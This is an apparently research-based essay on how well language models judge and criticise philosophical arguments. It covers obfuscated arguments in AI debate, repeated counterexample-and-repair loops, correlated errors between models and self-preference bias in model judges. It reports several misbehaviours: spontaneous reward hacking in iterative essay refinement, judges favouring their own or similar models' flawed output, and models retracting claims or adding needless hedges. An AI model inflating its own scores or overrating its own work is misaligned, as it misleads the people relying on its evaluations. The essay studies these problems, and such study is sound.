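In a simple version of an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), an author claims that a huge number is prime. The author divides the possible factors up to its square root into a thousand ranges and asserts separately that each range contains no factor. The number is actually the product of two large primes, so exactly one of the thousand assertions is false. A fast test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so the critic knows that one of the assertions is wrong. To identify which one, the critic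 would have to narrow down the location of a factor, which is far harder.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the critic in such a case can only guess. If the judge upholds only objections that identify the faulty step, the argument has a 99.9% chance of surviving one guess. If the judge accepts "there is a mistake somewhere", the argument fails, but a critic can make the same complaint about any long argument.

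In the prime number example, an independent test shows that the conclusion is false. Philosophical arguments rarely have such a test. The ontological argument, for example, tries to prove God's existence from the concept of God. Bertrand Russell remarked that it is easier to feel sure this argument is fallacious than to say where the fallacy lies. A defender can reply that this feeling is only prejudice against the conclusion, and the judge has no neutral way to decide who is right.

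Cooper and colleagues think obfuscated arguments are at least as serious a problem in philosophy as elsewhere, which is partly why they included the clarity score. Their rubric also tells raters to give little or no credit to a critique that says a position is unjustified without identifying a specific flaw. This protects sound arguments from vague objections, but it also lets a flawed argument survive if nobody can locate the flaw.

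*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes that the critic should estimate how likely each step is to be wrong. In the example above, the critic would give each assertion a one-in-a-thousand chance of being false. Each step looks safe on its own, but the probabilities add up to one expected error, enough to show that the steps don't establish the conclusion. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls obfuscated arguments the primary failure mode for its claim that a debate would reach the same result as an exhaustive examination. It is optimistic that prover-estimator debate can avoid them.

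Someone testing a philosophical argument could likewise ask the critic how confident it is in each step. If an argument needs twenty independent steps and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only about 36%, even though no single step seems doubtful enough to object to. But the result depends heavily on the estimates. At 99% per step, the chance would be about 82%, and for conceptual questions there is no record of past successes and failures to show which estimate to trust.

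### When experts disagree

Defenders of model judges can reply that experts also disagree about philosophical objections, so a model that departs from an expert's rating hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Some of the ratings support this. One position in the dataset is that poverty doesn't restrict people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. After discussion, three raters scored this critique between 0.70 and 0.78 overall, and the fourth gave it 0.35. If a critique succeeds when it scores above 0.5, the position fails according to three raters and survives according to the fourth. They disagreed mainly about how intuitive the comparison was.

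Such cases were uncommon. Cooper and colleagues had four people independently rate the same 52 critiques, and two more rate some of them. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. By the end, only three large disagreements remained. Most of the large differences had arisen because raters read a position or critique differently or expected different amounts of detail, and discussion usually settled them. Raters came to agree closely on the strength of a critique even when they held opposite views about its conclusion. This is good evidence that people can judge an objection without first settling the question it concerns, although the raters worked together on the project and might agree less with philosophers outside it.

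GPT-5's ratings differed more from these experts' ratings than the experts' ratings differed from each other. On an error measure that combines all the scores, another researcher's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on 209 critiques, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Measured against the final average on the shared critiques, the individual raters' errors before discussion ranged from 0.081 to 0.127, and GPT-5's was 0.169. That comparison favours the people somewhat, because the average includes their own final scores. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but in the August 2026 results they still scored below the level that expert agreement suggests is possible.

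Agreement between models and people also depends on what they are judging. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues, 2026), six models, a teacher and fellow students graded 35 counterarguments written by students. For all but one model, agreement with the human grades was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is modest, although Adewumi and colleagues describe the grades as generally aligned. The grades also covered style and references.

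Expert disagreement is a reason to trust any single ruling less, whoever makes it. The experts in the dataset also worked harder than most people who test an argument on a chatbot. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, rating one critique took at least several minutes and sometimes more than thirty. Even so, first impressions were unreliable. When Cooper reviewed her ratings of the shared critiques, before any discussion and with model ratings available for comparison, their average distance from the group's eventual consensus fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She and her colleagues attributed most of the improvement to the second look and little to the models.

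## What happens when arguments are revised after each objection

When an objection succeeds, most authors revise the argument and ask the critic again, often several times. Each round gives a flawed argument another chance to pass. The version that survives may be better than the original, or it may only be harder for that critic to fault.

Philosophers have long revised definitions in response to objections. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes, and Socrates asks about returning a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. Daily Nous' *The Philosophical Lexicon (updated)* (2025) revisits a joke dictionary, edited by Daniel Dennett, that includes a verb for revising too much. To "chisholm", after the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, is to make repeated small alterations to a definition, so that someone who starts with definition (d.8) ends up with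 (d.8) and a long row of prime marks.

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models revise definitions thousands of times.

### Thousands of counterexamples and repairs

The game takes its name from a pastime of philosophy graduate students. In this version, models did all the attacking and repairing.

1. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition for each of 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. For example, a friend was "a person you like who also likes you".
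2. A model described a realistic case that the definition would classify wrongly.
3. Another model, or a fresh instance of the same one, rewrote the definition to deal with that case. Its instructions ruled out switching to a different concept, making the definition trivial or merely listing exceptions.
4. The rewritten definition then faced a new counterexample.

These chains had an author and a critic but no judge, so every counterexample led to a repair, whether or not the counterexample was valid. Claude Opus 4.5 assessed the counterexamples separately and counted one as valid if it showed that the definition was too broad or too narrow. A counterexample was invalid if the definition already gave the right answer, or if the case was confusing or unrealistic.

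| | Self-play | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, picked at random for each step |
| Chains × rounds | 120 × 10 | 120 × 50 |
| Valid counterexamples in the first round | 69% | 48% |
| Valid counterexamples late in the chain | 17–30% (rounds 6–10) | 9% (round 50) |
| Valid counterexamples overall | 36% | 21% |

In self-play, Opus rejected nearly two thirds of its own counterexamples. Drucker and Mahowald think self-play did better mainly because Opus was the more capable critic, though mixing models may also have done some harm.

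In half of the chains, the models received all the earlier counterexamples and repairs, and in the other half they received only the current definition. Including this history made almost no difference. In self-play, 35% of counterexamples were valid with it and 36% without it.

The definitions in the mixed chains grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Opus also rated the definitions themselves from 1 to 5. Its accuracy ratings rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its conciseness ratings fell from 4.9 to 1.7. Despite the instructions, the longer definitions tended to become lists of special cases.

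### Where people and the model disagreed

The validity figures are probably too high, because Opus accepted counterexamples too readily. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from the first, third and fifth rounds of self-play, without knowing which round each came from. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%.

Five people and Opus judged the same 60 items, which gives 300 comparisons between a person's verdict and Opus's. The verdicts differed in 108 of these, and in 96 of those the person rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted. Human raters therefore agreed with only 47% of Opus's acceptances but 90% of its rejections. The raters also often disagreed with each other. Any two gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the items, depending on the pair.

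One chain began with the definition "A game is an activity done for fun." The critic described a professional poker player who is stressed and not enjoying the game. All five raters and Opus accepted this counterexample, since poker is still a game when a player isn't enjoying it.

The critic then attacked the repaired definition with the case of children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Opus accepted this counterexample too, on the grounds that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all treat make-believe as a game. Four of the five people rejected it because they didn't think make-believe without rules was a game. If those four are right, the first repair fixed a real flaw and the second made the definition worse by including something that isn't a game.

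Some counterexamples failed for simpler reasons. When a definition of "neighbor" required close proximity, the critic described a rural family whose nearest neighbor lives two miles away. All the raters and Opus rejected this counterexample because two miles can be close in the countryside. A model told to repair the definition would still have had to change something. Drucker and Mahowald call such targets for repair "phantom problems".

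### Why the counterexamples got worse

Valid counterexamples may have become less common because the repairs worked. The critic had to produce a counterexample every time, so it would have produced an invalid one whenever no valid one existed. But the definitions may instead have kept their flaws and become too long and complicated for the critic to find the flaws.

These explanations have very different implications for a definition that survives. Suppose every starting definition is flawed and the critic finds a flaw 69% of the time, but later only 23% of its counterexamples are valid. This would happen if repairs had removed the flaws from two thirds of the definitions and the critic were still as good at finding flaws. A definition that then survived another round, with a perfect judge, would have about an 87% chance of being free of flaws. The same 23% would result if every definition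 were still flawed and the critic had become a third as likely to find a flaw. Survival would then not be evidence that a definition is good, because every surviving definition would be flawed.

Some of the results suggest that flaws remained. In the mixed chains, accuracy ratings levelled off after two rounds, while valid counterexamples kept getting rarer. If repairs had been removing flaws, the ratings should have kept rising. This is weak evidence, because a five-point scale might not register small improvements, and the same model rated accuracy and judged the counterexamples.

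Drucker and Mahowald had a model list the conditions in each self-play definition. In the definitions of "expert", the condition that an expert must understand principles and not just possess knowledge appeared or disappeared about four times per chain. Adding or removing such a condition usually changes who counts as an expert, so some of those versions were probably wrong. Yet Opus judged only 23% of the counterexamples to "expert" valid, one of the lowest rates for any concept. The critic may therefore have been missing flaws, although some of the apparent changes could be labelling mistakes.

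Better data could separate the two explanations:

- Philosophers could write counterexamples to early and late definitions. If they found many good ones where the models found few, the models would be at fault.
- Researchers could plant the same flaw in a short definition and a long one, and compare how often the critic finds it.
- Experts could classify a fixed set of cases in advance. Researchers could then score every definition on those cases, which would measure its accuracy without relying on a critic.

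In Drucker and Mahowald's study, people judged the models' counterexamples but didn't play the game themselves, so nobody knows whether philosophers would have done better over the same number of rounds. Drucker and Mahowald say that human philosophers do produce better definitions and counterexamples over long periods, and point to work on causation.

### Fitting a definition to mistaken counterexamples

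In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023) describes how philosophers trying to define terms such as "know" and "cause" produced ever more complex definitions, each of which provoked new counterexamples. They added an alternative with "or" when a definition was too narrow and a requirement with "and" when it was too broad. A change that solved one problem often caused another, and Williamson sees no sign that the definitions were converging on a correct one.

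He compares this to *overfitting*, a familiar mistake in science. Suppose a scientist measures one quantity at *n* values of another and plots the results. A polynomial with *n* adjustable coefficients can pass through all *n* points. But some measurements will be wrong, and the curve passes through those too, so it will usually miss the next points the scientist collects. Adding more coefficients to fit the new points repeats the mistake. A simpler curve that misses a few points often predicts better, and it makes the faulty measurements easier to spot.

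A philosopher's verdict on an imagined case is usually right but sometimes wrong, so someone who repairs a definition after every counterexample builds the mistaken verdicts into it. This problem was much worse for the models in the Counterexample Game. If 21% of the counterexamples in a mixed chain were valid, about 40 of its 50 repairs responded to invalid counterexamples.

Even a valid counterexample can lead to a bad repair. After the poker case, someone might redefine a game as an activity done for fun or for money. That definition includes the poker player, but it also makes dentistry a game. Adding "except by professionals" excludes dentistry, but it excludes the poker player again. It would be more promising to drop the player's motives from the definition and look for what poker, chess and tag have in common. A critic that tests only whether the last counterexample still works would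 accept "for fun or for money" as readily as a better definition.

Added complexity is sometimes justified. Williamson gives the example of Saul Kripke's theory of statements about what is possible or necessary, which added a new element, the "possible world", to existing models of logic and was highly successful. That addition accounted for a whole class of statements, whereas an exception for poker players accounts for one case.

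Williamson thinks "know" and "cause" have no correct definitions of the kind philosophers wanted, not that philosophers discarded correct ones because of mistaken counterexamples. If he is right, revising a definition after each objection will never produce a correct one, and a definition that survives does so only because the critic has run out of objections.

### When scores rise but the writing doesn't improve

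The same problem arises with essays. Pan, He and colleagues had a model revise 23 college application essays over five rounds (*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, 2024). Another instance of the same model gave feedback and a score each time, and people with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same criteria.

With GPT-3.5, the model judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation kept improving by both measures, but human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or declined. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge made the same mistakes about what good writing is because they were the same model. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and both models are now old.

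The inflated scores depended on how much of the conversation the judge could see. When Pan and colleagues gave the same essays to a fresh instance of GPT-3.5 that saw one draft at a time and no history, its scores stayed close to the human scores. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was also no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Someone who has revised an argument in a long chat should therefore get the final verdict in a new chat, without the earlier drafts.

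A higher score may also be due to chance. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had a model review and edit 984 research papers for ten rounds, allowing only superficial changes. The model's overall score rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. When the model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% of the scores rose and 28% fell. The edits therefore had a small effect, and most of the papers that scored higher might have done so without them. No human reviewers compared the original and edited papers.

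Extra work can improve a text even when the objections contribute little. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, found that average scores for student-style projects rose from 59% to 76% over two revisions. About half of the difference between rounds was within the grader's noise. For six of the seven models, projects revised with feedback averaged 78% when other models graded them, while projects revised for the same amount of time without feedback averaged 74%. The Counterexample Game had no such comparison, so it can't show how much of the early rise in accuracy was due to the counterexamples.

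### Hedging until the critic is satisfied

An author can also answer an objection by claiming less. A conclusion qualified with "in some cases" or "this does not establish that" is harder to attack because it tells the reader less.

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models add unsupported qualifications when revising text. They gave models various instructions for revising 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. The models added almost no unsupported qualifications when told only to polish a paragraph, and added the most when told to address a reviewer's likely concerns.

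In another experiment, each model reviewed a paragraph, revised it in response to its own review, and repeated both steps twice. The instructions forbade new results or analyses, so the model could answer an objection only by rewording. The paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length. After one round, three recent GPT models had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. In one case, the authors had written that a network "has better stability properties", and the revision said that they did not claim this.

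Model reviewers gave hedged writing higher scores. Liao and colleagues compared paragraphs that a model had revised to meet a reviewer's concerns with versions the same model had polished, and two model reviewers scored the revised ones higher. When another model deleted only the qualifications, the overall score fell by 0.82 points out of 10 and the soundness score by 1.12. Lost content may explain part of the drop, which was larger when the deletions were longer. Four doctoral students who read revisions by GPT-6-astra found the hedged versions harder to read and thought their authors seemed less certain.

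Many of the retractions were improvements, though. Two other doctoral students checked GPT-6-astra's revisions against the full papers. They agreed that 13 of 18 retractions were warranted and that only one was unnecessary. The extra qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 of them, from three models, and both considered 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

Weakening an overstated claim after an objection, as Alice did when she restricted utilitarianism to finite cases, makes an argument more accurate, but only the weaker claim has survived criticism. A reader can check whether a claim was weakened by comparing the first and last versions of the conclusion.

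### Choosing which objections to answer

The models in the Counterexample Game had to answer every objection, but an author doesn't have to. A model that is shown all the objections and asked to ignore the weak ones can still answer some of them. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026) tried this with business reports, giving the model an estimate of how likely an ordinary reader was to raise each objection. The model still answered one with an estimated probability of 10%.

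Chang then used one instance of the model to produce objections, another to select those worth answering, and a third to write the report after seeing only the selected objections. The 25 reports written this way contained 2 needless defensive statements, compared with 59 when a model wrote the reports directly. They also kept 93% of the claims in the original drafts, up from 80%. The test was small, and a model did the counting.

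An author could do the same with an argument by having a model judge the objections in a separate conversation and passing on only those it accepts. But a model that accepts bad objections as readily as Opus 4.5 would let many through, so a person should check the ones it accepts.

It also helps to compare each new version with the previous one and keep whichever is better. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) describes a system that stops revising when a judge no longer prefers the new answer. Without the judge, the answers grew wordier, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. The comparison is only as good as the judge, so hedges will remain if the judge rates hedged answers higher.

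Some flaws will probably survive any kind of revision. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises research papers in response to reviews and can run new experiments to answer them. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was carried out but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea, partly because it had to leave each paper's central contribution alone. Philosophers often impose the same restriction on themselves. Someone determined to keep a doubtful central premise can define every term and fill every gap around it. After several rounds, the argument may look much stronger but still depend on that premise.

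## Whether author and critic make the same mistakes

A doubtful premise can survive many rounds of criticism if the critic finds it as plausible as the author did. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of flaw that both miss, however often they look. The more similar an author's and a critic's mistakes are, the more blind spots they share. Researchers have mostly measured that similarity on questions with known answers.

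### How to measure shared mistakes

Counting how often two models give the same answer is misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right on a random 90% of questions will both be right on 81% of them by chance, compared with 25% for two models that are each right half the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

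CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. An older measure, error consistency, is based only on whether each model was right, so two models that got every question wrong in different ways would count as perfectly consistent. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

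*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, *agreement when both err*, which is how often two models gave the same wrong answer to the questions they both got wrong. With four options per question, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time.

The table applies these measures to three invented pairs of models, each answering 300 four-option questions.

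| | Independent pair, each 90% accurate | Similar pair, each 90% accurate | Similar pair, each 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 243 | 255 | 150 |
| Only one right | 54 | 30 | 60 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1 | 12 | 72 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Same answer overall | 81% | 89% | 74% |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Agreement when both err | 33% | 80% | 80% |

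The independent pair gives the same answer more often than the less accurate pair, although it shares only one mistake and the less accurate pair shares 72. The two similar pairs have the same rate of agreement when both models err, even though both models are wrong on 15 questions in one pair and on 90 in the other. That rate measures how similar two models' mistakes are when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong.

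### Accurate models make more similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues used results from two public leaderboards that rank models by test scores. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models gave the same answer to 60% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The chance rate was lower there because most of the questions had ten options.

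Some of this excess may come from the questions. People who write multiple-choice tests include tempting wrong answers, and two models could fall for the same ones without having much else in common. Fallacies can be tempting too, so a critic could still miss the same mistake that an argument's author made.

When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer. In a regression, having the same developer was associated with 6.6 more percentage points of this agreement on Hugging Face and 2.2 more on Helm. Having the same architecture, which Kim and colleagues could identify only on Hugging Face, was associated with another 7.6 points. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they had different developers. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the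 regression predicts about 5 more points of agreement on Hugging Face and 13.5 more on Helm. On Helm, two such models from different companies would therefore tend to share more of their wrong answers than two models of average accuracy from the same company.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests and within individual subjects. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend wasn't simply a result of the most accurate models failing on questions that are hard for all models. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are.

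These models are from early 2025 or before, and the questions were all multiple choice. Neither study shows why accurate models make similar mistakes. If the trend has continued, a user who replaces both author and critic with newer models will get arguments with fewer flaws, but the critic will be more likely to miss the ones the author missed.

### Forecasts and true-or-false claims

Two studies from 2026 give very different figures for the correlation between models' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probability forecasts on 568 already resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions whose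 answers the models had probably seen in training.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether statements were true and measured how strongly two models' mistakes correlated on the false statements. They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal state whether a statement is true. The probes' mistakes were no more independent than the models' answers, though they might have been if models reached the same answer in different ways.

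| Study | Quantity | Expected by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Agreement when both err | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Agreement when both err | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Spiro | Correlation of forecast errors | 0 | 0.77 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, answers | Correlation of mistakes on false statements | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, probes | Correlation of mistakes on false statements | 0 | 0.28 |

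These results are compatible because they measure different things. The 0.60 on Helm is the share of answers that match, and chance alone would produce 0.33. The Helm result is therefore 40% of the way from chance to complete agreement, compared with 34% for the Hugging Face result.

Spiro's correlation of 0.77 is high partly because every forecaster faces the same outcome. Suppose one model gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 20%. If the event happens, their errors are −0.9 and −0.8, and if it doesn't, they are 0.1 and 0.2. The outcome shifts both errors in the same direction, whatever the models got wrong. Two forecasters who knew the exact chance of every uncertain event would have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1, without sharing any blind spot. The models in this experiment also saw only the question and some background, so they may have lacked the same news.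 Spiro compares 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these 568 questions.

The figures from Gorbett and colleagues are closer to what matters for an argument, where an author accepts a false premise and a critic either challenges it or doesn't. They break the share of false claims that both models accept into two parts:

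shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose each model accepts 30% of false claims. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept the same 9% of them. With a correlation of 0.25, that overlap rises to about 14%, so the second model accepts nearly half of the false claims that the first one accepts, instead of 30%.

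A critic can lower the shared error by being more accurate or by making mistakes that are less correlated with the author's. In the example, a critic that accepts only 20% of false claims lowers the shared error to 10.6% if the correlation stays the same. A critic that still accepts 30%, but whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.15 with the author's, lowers it only to 12.2%.

These calculations need an answer key, which conceptual questions don't have. Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared mistakes without one by asking models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share a mistake. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and these contradictions were enough to prove that at least 2% to 11%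 were.

An author could try this on a premise by asking two models, in separate conversations, whether it is true and whether its negation is true. But the check only detects contradictions, so if both models accept a false premise and reject its negation, their answers look the same as if they had correctly accepted a true one.

### Why models favour their own work

When one model is both author and critic, shared mistakes can show up as *self-preference*, a tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. Researchers measuring this have to allow for cases where the model's output really was better.

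*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve models as judges, using requirements that a program could check. The models judged whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, and whether texts followed instructions such as using no commas. The study then compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs and those of unrelated models. On code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass a failure of its own as one from an unrelated model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely. The effect was weaker for the instructions, where only two judges showed a statistically significant bias.

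GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was far more likely to make mistakes when judging its own faulty code. This could happen without the model favoring its own code, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program is likely to misunderstand it again when checking the program. The same would apply to a model that bases an argument on a confused reading of a concept and then checks the argument using the same reading.

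Hiding the author's name does little to reduce models' bias toward their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that concealing which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. This fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that telling a model who wrote a piece of code barely changed its ratings.

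*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

The bias can also work against human authors. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) describes how Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models also preferred their own output to better human work. A philosopher who lets a chatbot choose between an original paragraph and the chatbot's rewrite should therefore be wary of its choice.

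Using a different model as the judge doesn't fully solve the problem, because judges also favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Across 39 models, all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, as measured by CAPA, even after controlling for accuracy.

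Kim and colleagues describe what happens when a judge model grades another model's answers by comparing them with its own. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it gave the same one, and marks a right answer as wrong if its own answer is wrong. Judges therefore tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. A critic that has less knowledge than the author could likewise miss flaws in an argument and wrongly object to the parts it misinterprets.

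### Whether models hold the same philosophical positions

The evidence so far concerns questions with known answers. To compare models' positions in philosophy, David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave several models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which had asked professional philosophers for their views on 100 questions. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* quotes his finding that the models "often agree with each other, even when the philosophers tend to disagree". The models favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, for example, and their answers resembled those of people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

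Freeborn is cautious about calling these answers beliefs, because they could be inconsistent and might change with the prompt or under pressure from a user. He still thinks they show which views models express in the kind of conversation most users have with them.

Models that agree on a position don't necessarily miss the same flaws in arguments. Cooper and colleagues' raters came to agree on how strong a critique was even when they disagreed about its conclusion. Likewise, a model can raise objections to a view it would endorse in a survey. Models might also agree on a position because the arguments for it are good.

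But a shared position could matter when an argument relies on it as a premise. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no consciousness. The zombie argument goes as follows:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

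In *how different llms answered philpapers 2020 survey*, a small test of five models, one model answered that zombies are conceivable but not possible. A critic with that view has a reason to attack the zombie argument's premise that whatever is conceivable is possible, but none to attack its premise that zombies are conceivable, although some philosophers think they only seem conceivable. If an author with the same view used the premise that zombies are conceivable in a different argument, the critic might not challenge it.

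The risk is probably greater with unstated assumptions. An argument against eating meat might take for granted that an animal's pain matters as much as a person's. A philosopher who eats meat would probably notice the assumption, but a critic inclined to accept it might not see that the argument depends on it. Researchers could test this by putting the same fallacy into arguments for conclusions that models usually endorse and arguments for conclusions they usually reject. If models found the fallacy less often in the first group, their shared positions would be causing them to miss the same mistakes.

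#### Asking a model to imitate other philosophers

A user might try to get around this by asking the critic to object as a Kantian or a specialist in some field would. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) tested how well seven models could imitate 277 real philosophers. They gave each model the philosophers' profiles, including their specialities and where they had studied, and asked it to answer the PhilPapers questions as each person. The real philosophers' answers to a question varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' answers.

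Some of this difference is unavoidable. A profile doesn't determine what someone thinks, so the best guess for two philosophers with similar profiles may be the same even if they disagree. Shi and Haupt also set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the variation between runs. But the models also made more serious errors. They connected a philosopher's views on different questions more tightly than real philosophers do, and they assumed that specialists in a field mostly agree when the survey data showed no such pattern.

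Training one small model on real philosophers' answers from 2009 made the connections between views more realistic but further reduced the variation in its answers. A panel of imitated philosophers may therefore raise the stereotyped objections of each school and miss the unusual combinations of views that real philosophers hold. This is a guess, because Shi and Haupt didn't ask for objections.

### Three pairings of author and critic

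None of these studies measured how often an author and a critic miss the same flaws in philosophical arguments. They give some reason to expect this overlap to differ among three common pairings of author and critic.

#### A model and the same model

An author and critic probably share the most blind spots when they are the same model. The flaws left in a finished argument are mainly ones that the model did not notice, or did not count as flaws, while writing it. Criticising the argument in a new conversation may help a little, but the model still has the same misconceptions. Pombal and colleagues' results for code suggest that shared blind spots can matter a great deal even when the model is an excellent critic of other models' work.

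#### A model and another developer's model

Switching to another developer's model helps, though perhaps less than users expect. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family, such as two versions of Llama, with pairs from different families. With one kind of probe, the correlation between the models' mistakes fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

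The cross-family pairs were at a disadvantage because they included two families with only one model each, both relatively inaccurate. When the researchers left those families out, average accuracy was about the same for within-family and cross-family pairs. Shared error was then either 0.9 points lower across families or no lower, depending on the probe. It varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a critic's accuracy should matter more to an author than which company made it. However, these models judged fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues suggest that mistakes may correlate more when one model judges text that another wrote.

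Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong (about 22% of the test). Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Better evidence for choosing a different critic comes from an experiment in which Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers. The stronger models improved more when their mistakes had initially overlapped less with those of the weaker models. This relationship weakened but remained after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. A weaker model can therefore contain knowledge that a stronger one lacks, and an objection based on that knowledge could help the author. Pombal and colleagues similarly found that a majority vote among judges from five model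 families was less biased than a single judge, although some bias remained.

#### A person and a model trained on human writing

A human author and a model differ in more ways than two models do. The model doesn't get tired or attached to a thesis, and it has learned from far more text than anyone could read, so it should be good at catching mistakes peculiar to the author, such as overlooking a well-known objection or using a term in two senses.

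A language model may be much worse at catching mistakes that are common among the people whose writing it learned from. Spiro compared how far language models and human forecasters overestimated the chance of events in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters could have been copying a chatbot, the two sets of overestimates had a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, for example, both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by about 25 percentage points. The result is suggestive, but a correlation based on five areas is very uncertain.

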